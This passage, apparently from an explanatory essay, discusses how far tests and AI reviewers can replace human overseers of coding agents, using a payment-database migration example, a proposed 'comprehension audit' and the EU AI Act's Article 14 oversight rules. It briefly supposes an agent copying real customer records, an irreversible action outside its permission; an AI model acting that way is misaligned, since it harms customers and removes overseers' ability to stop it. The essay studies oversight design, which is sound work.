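The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that people with conflicting needs will always disagree about what an agent should have done. They also point out that safety frameworks and laws already require oversight, but that doesn't show that oversight works.

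### What a check can stand in for

Both sides can be right about different facts. A test or an AI reviewer can replace a person's attention if someone has stated what a correct result is and the check can see everything it needs to compare with that statement. The payment run has facts of both kinds:

| What someone needs to know | What could find out without the overseer | What is left for a person |
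|---|---|---|
| Did every payment reach the new database? | A program that compares the two databases | Almost nothing |
| Does a double click still produce only one refund? | The duplicate-refund test, if it runs | Deciding whether anyone may disable it |
| May the agent copy real customer records? | A rule that blocks the connection | Granting an exception and answering for it |
| Does anything outside the project use the old database? | The database's access log, if a check includes it | Knowing who relies on those programs, and warning them |
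| Does the company still want this change today? | Nothing in the code | The whole decision |

The last row matters because goals can change during a run. Suppose that at half past three the finance department asks everyone to leave the old database alone until it has closed the quarter's accounts. Even if all 412 tests passed and the AI reviewer found no problems, the developer would have to refuse the agent's change.

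Some entries will drop out of the right-hand column. An AI reviewer with access to design documents, past incidents and other teams' code might well find the finance team's job, and might also read the finance department's message. Yang and colleagues recommend supplying such knowledge. An agent can also look up the company's rule on whether customers' data may leave the live database, but if the rule allows exceptions, a person with the authority to make one has to decide.

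Even an excellent AI review can't undo an irreversible action, such as copying customer records, so a checkpoint has to stop the agent before it acts.

A team can divide the remaining knowledge among its members, so the overseer doesn't need to hold all of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. They must show that they thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, but they don't have to explain at the deepest level why an AI model behaves as it does. Someone on the team must understand each important aspect, though it can be a different person for each. If nobody understands an aspect, the team has to pause that work until somebody does.

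The audit resembles a freeze probe, except that the result has consequences. It fits the comparison with managers fairly well, because a manager may skip the details as long as a colleague can supply them. The audit is still a proposal, and its supporters will have to show that teams that pass let fewer serious faults through, and that people don't simply learn to give good explanations.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

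European law doesn't require overseers to know every step either. The AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those for certain sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws. A coding agent that moves a payment service to a new database probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

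Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
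- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For remote identification of people by face or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so the law also accepts less detailed oversight where less is at stake. Its main weakness is that it requires providers to make understanding possible but doesn't require anyone to show that a particular overseer understood a particular run. A provider could supply a complete trace and a stop button, and the overseer might still not know when to press it. Stopping "in a safe state" is also hard for an agent that is halfway through moving a database.

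Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.
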